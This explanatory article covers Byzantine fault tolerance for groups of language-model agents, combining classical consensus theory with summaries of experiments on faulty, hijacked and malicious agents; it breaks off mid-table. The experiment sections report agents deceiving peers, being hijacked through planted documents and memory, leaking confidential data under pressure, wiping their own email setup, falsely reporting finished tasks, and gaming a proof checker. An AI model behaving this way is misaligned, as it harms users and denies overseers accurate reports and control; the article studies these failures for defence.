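# Byzantine faults in multi-agent AI systems: tolerating, finding and stopping faulty or malicious agents

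## What a Byzantine fault is, and what it means for AI agents

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component of a system may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. The term comes from distributed computing, the study of how machines work together by exchanging messages. Researchers in that field have studied for more than four decades how a group of machines can reach a joint decision when some of them are faulty and nobody knows which. Some aircraft control systems and blockchains use the methods they developed. More recently, researchers have applied the same ideas to groups of AI agents, where an agent may misread a document, fall under an outsider's control, or work against the group from the start.

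### From aircraft clocks to Byzantine generals

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins. On the jets of the time, the crew could take over from a failed computer or do without it. The new designs would be safe only while computers kept correcting the controls, so NASA paid for a project at the research institute SRI International to build a computer that was reliable enough. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the design. Several processors run the same task, and a processor that needs the output takes a majority vote of the copies, typically two out of three.

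The processors also have to keep roughly the same time, but one faulty clock can defeat the traditional method, in which each of three clocks reads the other two and sets itself to the middle value. Suppose clock A stands at 100 and clock B at 102, while clock C is broken in such a way that A reads it as 99 and B reads it as 103. A sees 99, 100 and 102, and stays at 100. B sees 100, 102 and 103, and stays at 102. Both good clocks have followed the rule, but neither has corrected itself, and they drift apart until the system fails. This can happen without malice, because two detectors can read the same degraded electrical pulse differently. Wensley and colleagues planned for such behaviour even where it looked absurdly malicious. The failure rate they were aiming for was too low to measure by testing, so they had to prove it mathematically, and they could leave out only failures they could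 show were improbable enough.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, generalized the clock problem. Each processor holds a private value, such as a sensor reading, and can only send messages to other processors one at a time. All nonfaulty processors must end up with the same list of everyone's values. The entries for nonfaulty processors must be correct, but the entries for faulty ones can be anything the nonfaulty processors agree on. The procedure does not have to reveal which processors are faulty. Without unforgeable signatures, agreement can be guaranteed only if less than a third of the processors are faulty, so tolerating one fault requires at least four processors. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed three were enough.

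The name came two years later. Lamport had noticed that another computing problem, the "dining philosophers", drew a lot of attention because it was told as a story, and he wanted a story for this problem too. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while a traitor can do anything, including telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat, so that only part of the army attacks.

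Lamport and colleagues required that all loyal generals decide on the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. They admitted that the second condition is hard to formalise, since it requires defining a bad plan, and they did not try. Instead they had the generals combine their opinions by a method such as majority vote. A few traitors can then change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argued that neither choice could be called bad in that case. This argument is reasonable for a siege, but much less so for a decision that has a right answer and cannot be reversed.

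### Seven agents and a database

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system, built on a language model, that takes in information from its environment, keeps state over many turns, carries out plans through sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings by using tools or communicating with other agents. The language model only turns input into output, usually text, and an ordinary program around it does the rest. The program combines the agent's standing instructions, the task and the history so far into one text, and the model writes a continuation. If the continuation requests a tool call, such as a database query, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

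Agents cooperate through this same text. Messages from other agents, tool results, and entries from shared memory (a store of notes that several agents can read and write) all become part of an agent's input. Nothing in the text reliably distinguishes a genuine instruction from a sentence in a web page that looks like one.

Suppose a company wants to delete an old production database that live services may still be using, and it lets seven agents decide. The company runs agents 1 to 5, and an outside company that manages its storage runs agents 6 and 7. An agent's operator is the party that runs it and answers for it, so this group has two operators, and neither can inspect the other's agents. Each agent receives the same request, checks the usage logs, backup records and retention policy, and sends its vote to the other six. Five votes to approve are enough to delete the database.

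A quorum is the number of matching votes a group requires before it acts. Engineers write *n* for the size of the group and *f* for the largest number of Byzantine members the design is meant to tolerate. Here *n* is 7, and the company has planned for an *f* of 2. There are also two outside agents, but the faulty agents won't necessarily be the outside ones.

### A silent agent and a two-faced one

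Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 6 vote to approve, agents 4 and 5 vote to reject, and agent 7 has not voted yet.

If agent 7 stops working before it votes, it has suffered a crash fault, meaning that it sends nothing more. The other agents all hold the same six votes, four of them approvals, so the database stays. If agent 7 crashes halfway through sending its vote, it can leave agents 1 to 3 with a fifth approval that agents 4 to 6 never received. The agents can repair this by passing on what they received, because some of them are missing a message but none of their reports conflict.

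With a Byzantine fault, agent 7 can send "approve" to agents 1, 2 and 3 and "reject" to agents 4, 5 and 6. Sending different messages to recipients who should all get the same one is called equivocation. Agents 1 to 3 then count five approvals, while agents 4 to 6 count four. If agent 1 holds the credentials for the storage system, it starts deleting the database. If agent 4 manages the applications, it keeps sending customers' orders to that database during the deletion.

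Agents that compare the messages they received may still be unable to identify the faulty agent, because the messages conflict. Pease and colleagues give an example with three processors, A, B and C, where C is faulty. C sends messages that suggest to A that C's value is 1 and that B is faulty, and others that suggest to B that C's value is 2 and that A is faulty. A then cannot tell whether B or C is faulty, and B cannot tell whether A or C is. Larger groups can resolve such conflicts, but they need more rounds of messages.

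In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, a tutorial on running copies of one service on several machines, Schneider (1990) thought it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures. For most other applications, he thought it enough to assume that a failing component stops in a way the others can detect. A system built on that assumption needs far fewer resources, but the assumption suits language-model agents badly because a faulty agent usually keeps producing fluent, well-formed messages.

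A designer wants the vote to have four properties. Agreement means that no two agents that follow the protocol reach different decisions. Agent 7's double message is an attack on agreement. Validity means that the inputs of the agents that follow the protocol constrain the decision. In the generals' version, if the commanding general is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent. In the database vote, if all the agents that follow the protocol reject the deletion, the others must not be able to get it approved. Both properties can hold even when the agents' votes are wrong.

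The remaining two are safety, meaning the group never reaches a wrong or conflicting decision, and liveness, meaning it eventually decides. A larger quorum improves safety but makes it easier for faulty agents to block a decision. If the company required all seven votes, a single silent agent could block the deletion for ever. If it required only three, two malicious agents and one careless one could delete the database.

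### Mistaken, hijacked and malicious agents

A mistaken agent follows the protocol but gives a wrong answer. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with seven participants included two such agents. They ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and initially got about a quarter of a set of mathematics problems right, while four agents on a stronger model got about four fifths right. The weak agents followed the procedure fully and made errors only because they were bad at mathematics.

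An agent is hijacked when someone other than its operator takes over its behaviour. Chu describes how this can happen without a break-in. During a routine web search, an agent retrieves a document prepared by an attacker. The document's contents enter the agent's long-term memory and influence its actions weeks later in an unrelated session. Nothing looks wrong at either point. The operator has changed nothing and may honestly vouch for the agent.

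A malicious agent is one that somebody has built or instructed to disrupt or mislead the group. The seventh participant in Lee and colleagues' experiment was malicious, and it claimed full confidence in its answers, a score of 1.0. Jo and Park (2025) consider more kinds of malicious behavior in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. In their model, a Byzantine agent may insert advertisements into its answers, give top scores to its allies and zero to everyone else, fail to respond, send different values to different agents, or collude with other Byzantine agents.

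Other agents often cannot tell which of these they are dealing with, because they see an agent's messages but not what caused them. Suppose agent 6 writes, "Approve: no queries in 90 days, backup verified." It may have read the log of a different database with a similar name. The log may have contained a planted sentence telling it to approve. Or its operator may want the database gone. The other six agents receive the same message in all three cases. Lee and colleagues' definitions therefore treat honest error and deliberate manipulation as indistinguishable to the remaining agents. Equivocation is a stronger sign of manipulation, since an agent that is merely mistaken sends everyone the same wrong vote, but a careful attacker doesn't need to equivocate.

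Researchers disagree about whether a mistaken agent counts as Byzantine. Lee and colleagues include it, calling it "faulty" as opposed to "adversarial", and note that its fault may be temporary, since another round of discussion can correct it. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, reserve the word for agents that may break the protocol. The definition can affect whether a group is within its fault limit. Suppose agents 6 and 7 are malicious and agent 3 has misread a log. By Lee and colleagues' definition, the group has three Byzantine members, which exceeds its limit of two, so its guarantees no longer hold. By He and Yu's definition, it has two, so the agents will still agree, although their decision may be wrong.

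Counting mistaken agents in *f* along with hijacked and malicious ones is more cautious, as He and Yu acknowledge, but it hides the difference between a group that disagrees and a group that agrees on a wrong answer. It is clearer to let *f* cover the hijacked and malicious agents and to track mistakes separately. A compliant agent (many papers say "honest") follows the protocol, whether or not its answers are right. A sound agent is a compliant agent whose answer is also right.

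### What the theory expects of the other agents

Classical fault tolerance allows faulty components to do anything, provided that all the others follow the protocol and compute the same correct result from the same input. Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting assumes that all nonfaulty processors will produce the same output, which they do as long as they use the same input. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), whose method made the theory fast enough for ordinary networks, requires every copy of a service to start in the same state and to be deterministic, so that the same operation on the same data always gives the same result. It also assumes that machines fail independently, and recommends different software, passwords and administrators to make that plausible.

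Under these conditions, a disagreement is evidence of a fault. In the SIFT aircraft computer, any difference between copies of an output meant that an error had occurred, and the system used its record of these errors to work out which unit was faulty.

Language-model agents do not meet these conditions. A model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the surrounding program usually draws one at random. Two compliant agents with identical instructions and evidence may therefore vote differently, so disagreement no longer shows that anything is broken. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), an experimental study of language-model agents trying to settle on a common number, starts from the observation that the classical guarantees are for deterministic algorithms and that it is unclear how they carry over.

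An operator can reduce the randomness by always taking the most probable fragment, but an agent may still misread the retention policy the same way every time. The larger problem is checking whether its answer is correct. For a bank transfer, a short program can check that the account holds enough money, and every nonfaulty machine will get the same answer. No such program exists for "is it safe to delete this database?" The agents' errors also may not be independent, since agents that share a model or a data source can make the same mistake.

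Part of the classical apparatus still works, because ordinary deterministic code can check signatures, count votes and enforce the quorum, leaving the language models only to form the judgements behind the votes. He and Yu's opening case shows the limits of these checks. An operator asks to widen a service account's rights from read-only inspection to write access over part of a production system. Several language-model validators receive the same request and the same evidence. They prove their identity, sign their votes, answer in time and do not equivocate. A quorum approves, and the change breaches a boundary meant to keep the control systems isolated.

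He and Yu use the term "epistemic fault" for a wrong judgement by a participant that has followed every rule of the protocol. They separate three questions that are easy to confuse after a successful vote: whether the participants agreed, whether the approved change met the application's own conditions, and whether carrying it out is safe. In the database vote, all seven agents might record the same five approvals even though the database is still taking orders. Or the approvals might be correct under the company's written policy, which requires 90 days without queries and a verified backup, but the deletion might still destroy the only records for an annual audit that nobody thought to include in the policy.

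## How much harm one bad agent does to a group

Before choosing *f* = 2, the company needs to know what one bad agent could do to the other six. It might block the vote, get a wrong decision through, or only make the group's answers somewhat worse, and each needs a different defence. Since 2024, researchers have put faulty agents into groups of language-model agents and measured the damage. Many of these studies used small or old models, and the researchers usually instructed the bad agents to misbehave, so the results are a better guide to which faults do the most harm than to how often faults will occur.

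### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer test agents with a simple game. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposes a number with its reasons, reads the others' proposals, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. Agreement is valid if all the compliant agents end with the same number and one of them started with it. No agent benefits from choosing one number over another. An ordinary program could reach valid agreement in every game without faults by having each agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round.

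The language models did much worse than that. Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no malicious agents reached valid agreement. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 14 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% of runs with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

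In some of these runs, the instructions warned that malicious agents might be present, and in the others they said everyone was honest. None of the groups actually contained a malicious agent. With the larger model, 75.4% of the groups told that everyone was honest reached valid agreement, against 59.1% of the warned groups, which also took about twice as long. The warning alone therefore lowered the rate of valid agreement by 16 percentage points. Adding such a warning to every agent's instructions may make agreement slower and less likely in every vote, even when no agent is misbehaving.

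Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight compliant agents on the larger model. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. In nearly all the failures, the group ran out of time before reaching agreement. False agreements stayed rare regardless of the number of Byzantine agents.

The rules of the game explain much of this. With four Byzantine agents the group has twelve members, so stopping takes eight votes. If all four traitors vote to continue, every compliant agent has to vote to stop, and one hesitant agent can keep the game going. The traitors' instructions recommended voting to continue and counted a timeout as a win. A false agreement was much harder to bring about. Either at least four compliant agents had to vote to stop while the numbers they saw still differed, or the whole group had to settle on a number that no compliant agent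 had started with, which the traitors had no reason to work for. The experiment therefore shows what saboteurs can do when they want delay, but an attacker who wants a particular outcome might behave quite differently. The traitors also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not send different votes to different agents, as agent 7 did.

The stopping rule cannot be the whole explanation, because groups with Byzantine agents also agreed less often in a similar game without a vote to stop, described in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026). Fifteen compliant agents had a fixed number of rounds to agree on a number, while some Byzantine agents proposed high numbers and others low ones. The agents used an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. In sets of ten runs, the group succeeded seven times with no Byzantine agents, once with two and three times with four.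 With six, it never succeeded, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

In classical theory, fifteen compliant agents can reach agreement despite as many as seven traitors. However, the theory guarantees only that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, and a model given a general instruction to move towards the others is not following that procedure. When ordinary code discarded the highest and lowest proposals before the models saw them, agreement rose to about 100%.

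Stronger models seem to be much better at agreeing. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network where each could see only its neighbours. The agents had 50 rounds to all choose the same colour, red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group settled on the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree. Six older open models reached agreement in 7.6% of 2,160 games. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 71% of 180 games, although it played under fewer conditions. It still failed whenever the network consisted of tight clusters and the agents could not send messages.

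None of these games put a strong model in a group with traitors, so they don't show how the Byzantine result would change with a stronger model. Jones and colleagues think the newer model succeeded because it switched colour more readily and was quicker to follow the majority of its neighbours. This should prevent many stalls among compliant agents, but it might also help an attacker who can make a wrong answer look like the majority view.

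### Teams that divide the work

Many agent teams divide the work instead of voting. For example, one agent writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third tests it. Such a team nearly always produces something, so the damage from a bad agent shows up in the quality of the result.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of organising a team. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents talk back and forth as equals. In a hierarchy, one agent sits above several others and sees their different versions of an answer. Huang and colleagues ran six existing systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle errors or by altering its messages on their way to the other agents.

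On a 100-point scale, the faulty agent lowered scores by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains. The order makes sense, since the agent at the top of a hierarchy can compare several answers, while an agent in a chain sees only the previous agent's output. But there were only two systems of each kind, and one of the chains and one of the flat teams did only coding, the task where scores fell most. Part of the gap may therefore come from the task rather than the structure. Across all systems, scores fell by 22.6 points in coding, 9.9 in mathematics, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation.

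Subtle errors did more harm than glaring ones. In three of the systems, putting errors in 60% of a message's lines did less damage than putting them in 40%, because the other agents noticed and asked for a correction. In one case the correction also removed an older bug, leaving the code better than it would have been without the fault. All six systems could be fooled by a comment saying the bug was already fixed, because the agents believed the comment over the code beneath it.

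The harm also depends on which agent is faulty. In the two systems where Huang and colleagues tested this, corrupting the agent that assigns the tasks lowered the coding score more than corrupting the agent that carries them out. In one chain, a faulty agent lowered the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3, and checking brought it back up to 75.0. The agents were told to challenge each other, and an extra agent reviewed every message.

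Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic found in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) that a mistaken agent and a malicious one can do very different amounts of damage. They tested a group of seven agents, in which three draft material, three revise it, and one writes the final answer. In one task, the final agent answers multiple-choice questions about a long text that only the other six have read. The mistaken agent had the same instructions as the other agents but had the wrong answer, and argued for it in good faith. The malicious agent knew it was there to mislead, also attacked the correct answer, and could make things up.

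With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters writing the final answers, accuracy was 97.4% when all the agents were truthful. One agent arguing in good faith for the wrong answer lowered it to 96.4%, and one deliberate deceiver lowered it to 87.8%. With a smaller model writing the final answers, the deceiver lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 71.8%. These figures measure how persuasive a deceiver is when the truthful agents have been given the correct answers in advance, and agents in real use would be less certain of their answers.

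The damage was far greater when each agent had read only part of the text. With a different final model, Mixtral-8x22B, one deceiver cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, not much above the 37.9% that the model scored with no help. Wolf and colleagues then removed the deceiver's contribution, as if that agent had crashed. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the final model and the kind of bad agent, even though the group had also lost the deceiver's part of the text.

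Having every agent check all the evidence before the database vote is expensive, so the company might have agents 1 to 3 read only the usage logs, 4 and 5 the retention policy, and 6 and 7 the backup records. Agents 6 and 7, the two outside agents, would then be the only ones that know whether a backup exists, and no other agent could contradict them.

On open-ended questions, a single deceiver reduced the group's win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%. The win rate is how often a judge model prefers the group's answers to those of an older model. The final model scored 38.1% working alone, so one deceiver eliminated the benefit of adding the other agents.

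### Compliant agents that copy a bad example

The limit *f* counts the agents that break the protocol, but a bad agent may also change what the compliant agents do. Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes a test of this in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team had to write a report, but the file it needed was in a folder it was told not to open. The correct response was to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all written beforehand by the researchers. Only the agent under test ran on a model.

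The agent broke the rule less often when teammates argued for opening the folder. In this part of the experiment, it broke the rule in 33% of runs without any pressure, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one of them asked it to return a favour.

Teammates' example influenced the agent, although argument had not. In the main experiment, teammates first promised to respect the rule, then reported that they had opened the folder after all, without giving reasons or asking for anything. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no such reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight. In the more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never named its teammates as a reason, and in about 90% it gave no explanation.

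These percentages come from one unnamed model in one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. An agent with a firmer tendency either way would probably have been swayed less. The result about direct persuasion may not hold elsewhere either. Seoul Shinmun's *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere gave six recent models 3,360 office tasks. They used three kinds of pressure: a fellow agent urging the model to skip a safety step, a memory of earlier exceptions, and a superior's order to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases without pressure and in 60.1% with two kinds combined. With all three, the rate was lower, at 50.3%.

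Agents can also pick up honest behaviour from each other. In a randomised experiment reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents cheated more when a teammate admitted to cheating and less when a teammate reported the problem honestly, and the honest teammate had the larger effect. Some of the cheating agents called cheating "the team norm". Agents running on GPT and Kimi models had usually written the expected answer into their code by the time the teammate spoke, which was too late to change their decision.

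In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) of the University of Waterloo tested whether a claimed consensus is enough to make a model give a wrong answer. The model had to find an identification number by linking three facts scattered through a system log. Every prompt also suggested a wrong number, and some versions added that two or more auditors, supposedly other well-known AI models, had already agreed on it. The auditors did not exist, and the prompt attributed no arguments to them.

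With software bug reports as the background text, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly when the prompt mentioned no auditors. When the prompt claimed that two auditors agreed on the wrong number, its accuracy fell to 23%. Its written reasoning often cited most of the facts needed for the right answer, so in many cases it seems to have done the reasoning and then given the auditors' number anyway. Claiming that five auditors agreed had no more effect than claiming that two did. Mentioning a single auditor who had not endorsed any answer changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text, which suggests that the claimed agreement caused the drop, not the mere presence of an auditor.

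The other two models did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro never fell below 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong number because of the auditors. Tests by the company AE Studio also found large differences between models. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, coding agents gave away a secret token in 15% of trials when a crowd of other agents offered them a solution in exchange, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum. The cheaper models accounted for much of this, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials. A company can reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, but it should test that model in a group, since good results on solo tasks are little help in predicting how it reacts to peers.

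Planning for two Byzantine agents may therefore not be enough in the database vote. Suppose agents 6 and 7 are malicious and announce their approvals first. If three of the company's own agents follow them, the deletion gets its five votes, even though the group is still within its limit of two Byzantine agents. The company can make this much harder by having every agent commit to its vote before seeing the others. The timing result from the cheating experiment suggests that this would help.

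### Two weeks in a live laboratory

The experiments so far have been short and tightly controlled. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory, a chat server and permission to run commands. They then invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They wanted to find out which failures are possible, so the study gives no failure rates.

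In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation, it wiped its own local email setup and said the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and the owner had to set up the agent's email again by hand.

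Other agents obeyed strangers. One researcher got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails by claiming to be in a hurry, and then got the full text of nine of them. Most of the emails on the list had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but forwarded the whole email containing it, along with bank and medical details. People hijacked these agents just by talking to them. Shapira and colleagues also recorded endless loops, blocked services, impersonation of owners, and unsafe habits that spread from one agent to another. Some attacks failed, and one agent refused to help forge emails.

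In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. A voting group depends on such reports being true whenever its members take each other's word for what they have checked.

Faults can also spread through whatever the agents share. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a problem so that the automatic checker accepted a trivial proof. Accepted proofs went straight into a shared library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Some agents noticed the cheating, warned the others and suggested fixes. Techno-Science's *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* reports a delayed attack through memory like the one Chu describes. Agents in a set of simulated worlds stored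 a malicious web address and visited it again about 46 hours later, so a check made straight after the attack could have missed it.

### Choosing the faults to plan for

The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of failure would do. If the database vote stalls, the company pays for some storage it doesn't need, and a person can look into it the next day. A wrong approval permanently destroys data, so the company should accept more stalls in exchange for fewer wrong approvals, and worry most about agents that mislead others. But when a group is deciding whether to lock a compromised account, each hour of delay helps the intruder, so even an agent that only refuses to vote is a serious threat.

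The table shows what each type of fault mainly damages. "Answer quality" refers to work such as writing code, where the group produces a better or worse result without voting.

| Fault | Safety | Liveness | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Little damage if the others share the messages they received | Blocks a decision if the quorum needs the missing vote | The group loses what that agent knew |
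| Mistaken agent | Adds a wrong vote | May withhold a vote the group needs | Small loss if others see the same evidence, larger in a chain |
| Hijacked agent | May approve harmful actions or leak data | May loop or disable its own tools | Depends on the attacker's aim |
| Malicious agent that stalls | Little damage in *Can AI Agents Agree?* | Severe, even with one such agent | Little damage, but the work may arrive late |
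| Malicious agent that misleads | May win over compliant agents and gain their votes | May split the group | From about 10 to nearly 50 points in the reading test by Wolf and colleagues |
| Agent that equivocates | Agents may act on conflicting decisions | Forces extra rounds of messages | Agents may work from different versions of the facts |

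## How many agents are needed to outvote the faulty ones

If messages carry no signatures, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to guarantee agreement when any *f* of them may be Byzantine. Tolerating one Byzantine agent therefore takes four agents, tolerating two takes seven, and tolerating three takes ten. A bare majority of compliant agents would be enough if everyone counted the same votes. But a Byzantine agent can equivocate, sending different messages to different agents, and the others then need extra members to settle on a single version of what it sent.

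### Why three generals are too few

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to one general, the commander, sending an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A group that can do this can also vote by having each general take a turn as commander and send out his own opinion. The loyal generals then all apply the same counting rule to the same list of opinions.

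Now take three generals, one of them a traitor. Lieutenant 1 has an order from the commander to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two ways this could have happened:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is lying.
- The commander is a traitor who ordered Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

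If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander. He can't tell this apart from the case where the commander is the traitor, so he must attack then too. But in that case Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a colleague who reports "attack", so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, and further rounds of questions don't help them as long as the traitor lies consistently.

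Lamport and colleagues told readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease, Shostak and Lamport gave the rigorous proof in their 1980 paper.

The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three. Suppose a procedure let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control two of the six parts, which the procedure can tolerate, so three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, no such procedure exists. The same argument works for any number of traitors *f*, with each of the three generals playing up to *f* parts, so 3*f* generals are never enough.

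The limit also applies when agents only need to agree approximately. Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another need as many members as generals who must agree on an exact time. No experiment can overturn a theorem about worst-case behaviour, so papers claiming that language-model agents can beat the one-third limit must rely on different assumptions or a weaker goal.

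### Four generals and one traitor

Adding a fourth general makes the problem solvable with what Lamport and colleagues call the oral-messages algorithm. The sender fully controls the content of an oral message, so a lieutenant can change an order when passing it on. The algorithm assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a general can detect a missing message. A missing order counts as "retreat". In the database vote, the natural default would be "reject".

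For one traitor, the procedure has three steps:

1. The commander sends his order to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the three orders he now holds, one from the commander and two from his colleagues.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenants 1 and 2 truthfully tell each other "attack", while Lieutenant 3 tells both of them "retreat". Each loyal lieutenant has then received "attack" twice and "retreat" once, so he follows the majority and attacks.

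Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. All three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so each ends up with the same three orders.

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from colleagues | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
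| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

The procedure takes nine messages. With two traitors, a lieutenant can no longer rely on a colleague's report alone, because the colleague may be telling others something else. The remaining lieutenants therefore treat each report as a new order and cross-check it in the same way. With seven agents, spreading one agent's vote takes three rounds of 6, 30 and 120 messages, or 156 in total. If all seven agents share their votes this way, they send 1,092 messages. A broken link between two agents also counts toward the number of faults the system can tolerate, because it looks the same as a fault in one of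 them.

### What signatures change

A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the generals sign their orders, a lieutenant can still withhold an order but can't forge one. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants catch him as soon as they exchange the orders they received. Both now hold the same two signed orders, know that the commander is a traitor, and apply the same rule to choose between the orders.

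The signed-messages algorithm extends this to any number of traitors. Each lieutenant who receives a new order adds his signature and sends it on to those who haven't signed it. By the last round an order carries *f* + 1 signatures. At most *f* of the signers are traitors, so at least one is loyal and has already made sure that everyone else gets the order.

In the database vote, agents 1 and 4 can detect agent 7's double message by comparing the signed votes they received. They find an approval and a rejection of the same request, both signed with agent 7's key. Each signed vote should name the request and include a serial number, because otherwise someone could reuse an old approval for a new deletion.

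A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. Agent 6 can sign "backup verified" without having looked at the backup. A hijacked agent usually signs with its genuine key, because the hijacker has changed what the agent writes but not the signing program. Signatures also don't help a group that bad agents can outvote, because five malicious agents would sign five approvals.

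Signatures reduce the number of agents the group needs only if there is a known limit on how long a working agent's message can take to arrive.

### Slow agents and dead ones

Both algorithms require agents to detect missing messages. In practice, this means setting a time limit, which works only if there is a known maximum delay and the agents' clocks roughly agree. The internet guarantees no maximum delay. Language-model agents make a time limit even harder to choose, because one may answer in seconds and another may spend twenty minutes reading logs.

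Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that if there is no limit on how long messages and processing may take, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the group ever decides. This holds even when every message eventually arrives intact, no process lies, and at most one stops working, because the others cannot tell a stopped process from a slow one.

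The proof first shows that at least one combination of initial votes leaves the outcome open. If every combination fixed the outcome in advance, then, because both outcomes must be possible, two combinations that differ in only one process's vote would lead to opposite decisions. But if that process stopped before sending anything, the others would see no difference between the two combinations and would have to decide the same way in both. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open position, every message can arrive at a moment that still leaves the outcome open. With sufficiently unlucky timing, all the messages arrive and the group never decides.

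Real groups are seldom that unlucky, and protocols can get around the theorem in two ways. Some use randomness and reach a decision with probability 1 rather than with certainty. Most practical protocols instead assume a little more about timing.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, defined networks whose timing is only partly predictable. Either a maximum message delay exists but nobody knows what it is, or the maximum is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards. Their protocols guarantee safety, meaning they never produce conflicting decisions, however badly the network performs. A network failure can interrupt liveness, the ability to reach a decision, but the protocols do reach one once the network stabilises.

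The table gives the smallest group that can tolerate *f* faults, according to Dwork and colleagues.

| Fault | Known maximum delay | Partly synchronous network |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Tolerates any number of faults | 2*f* + 1 |
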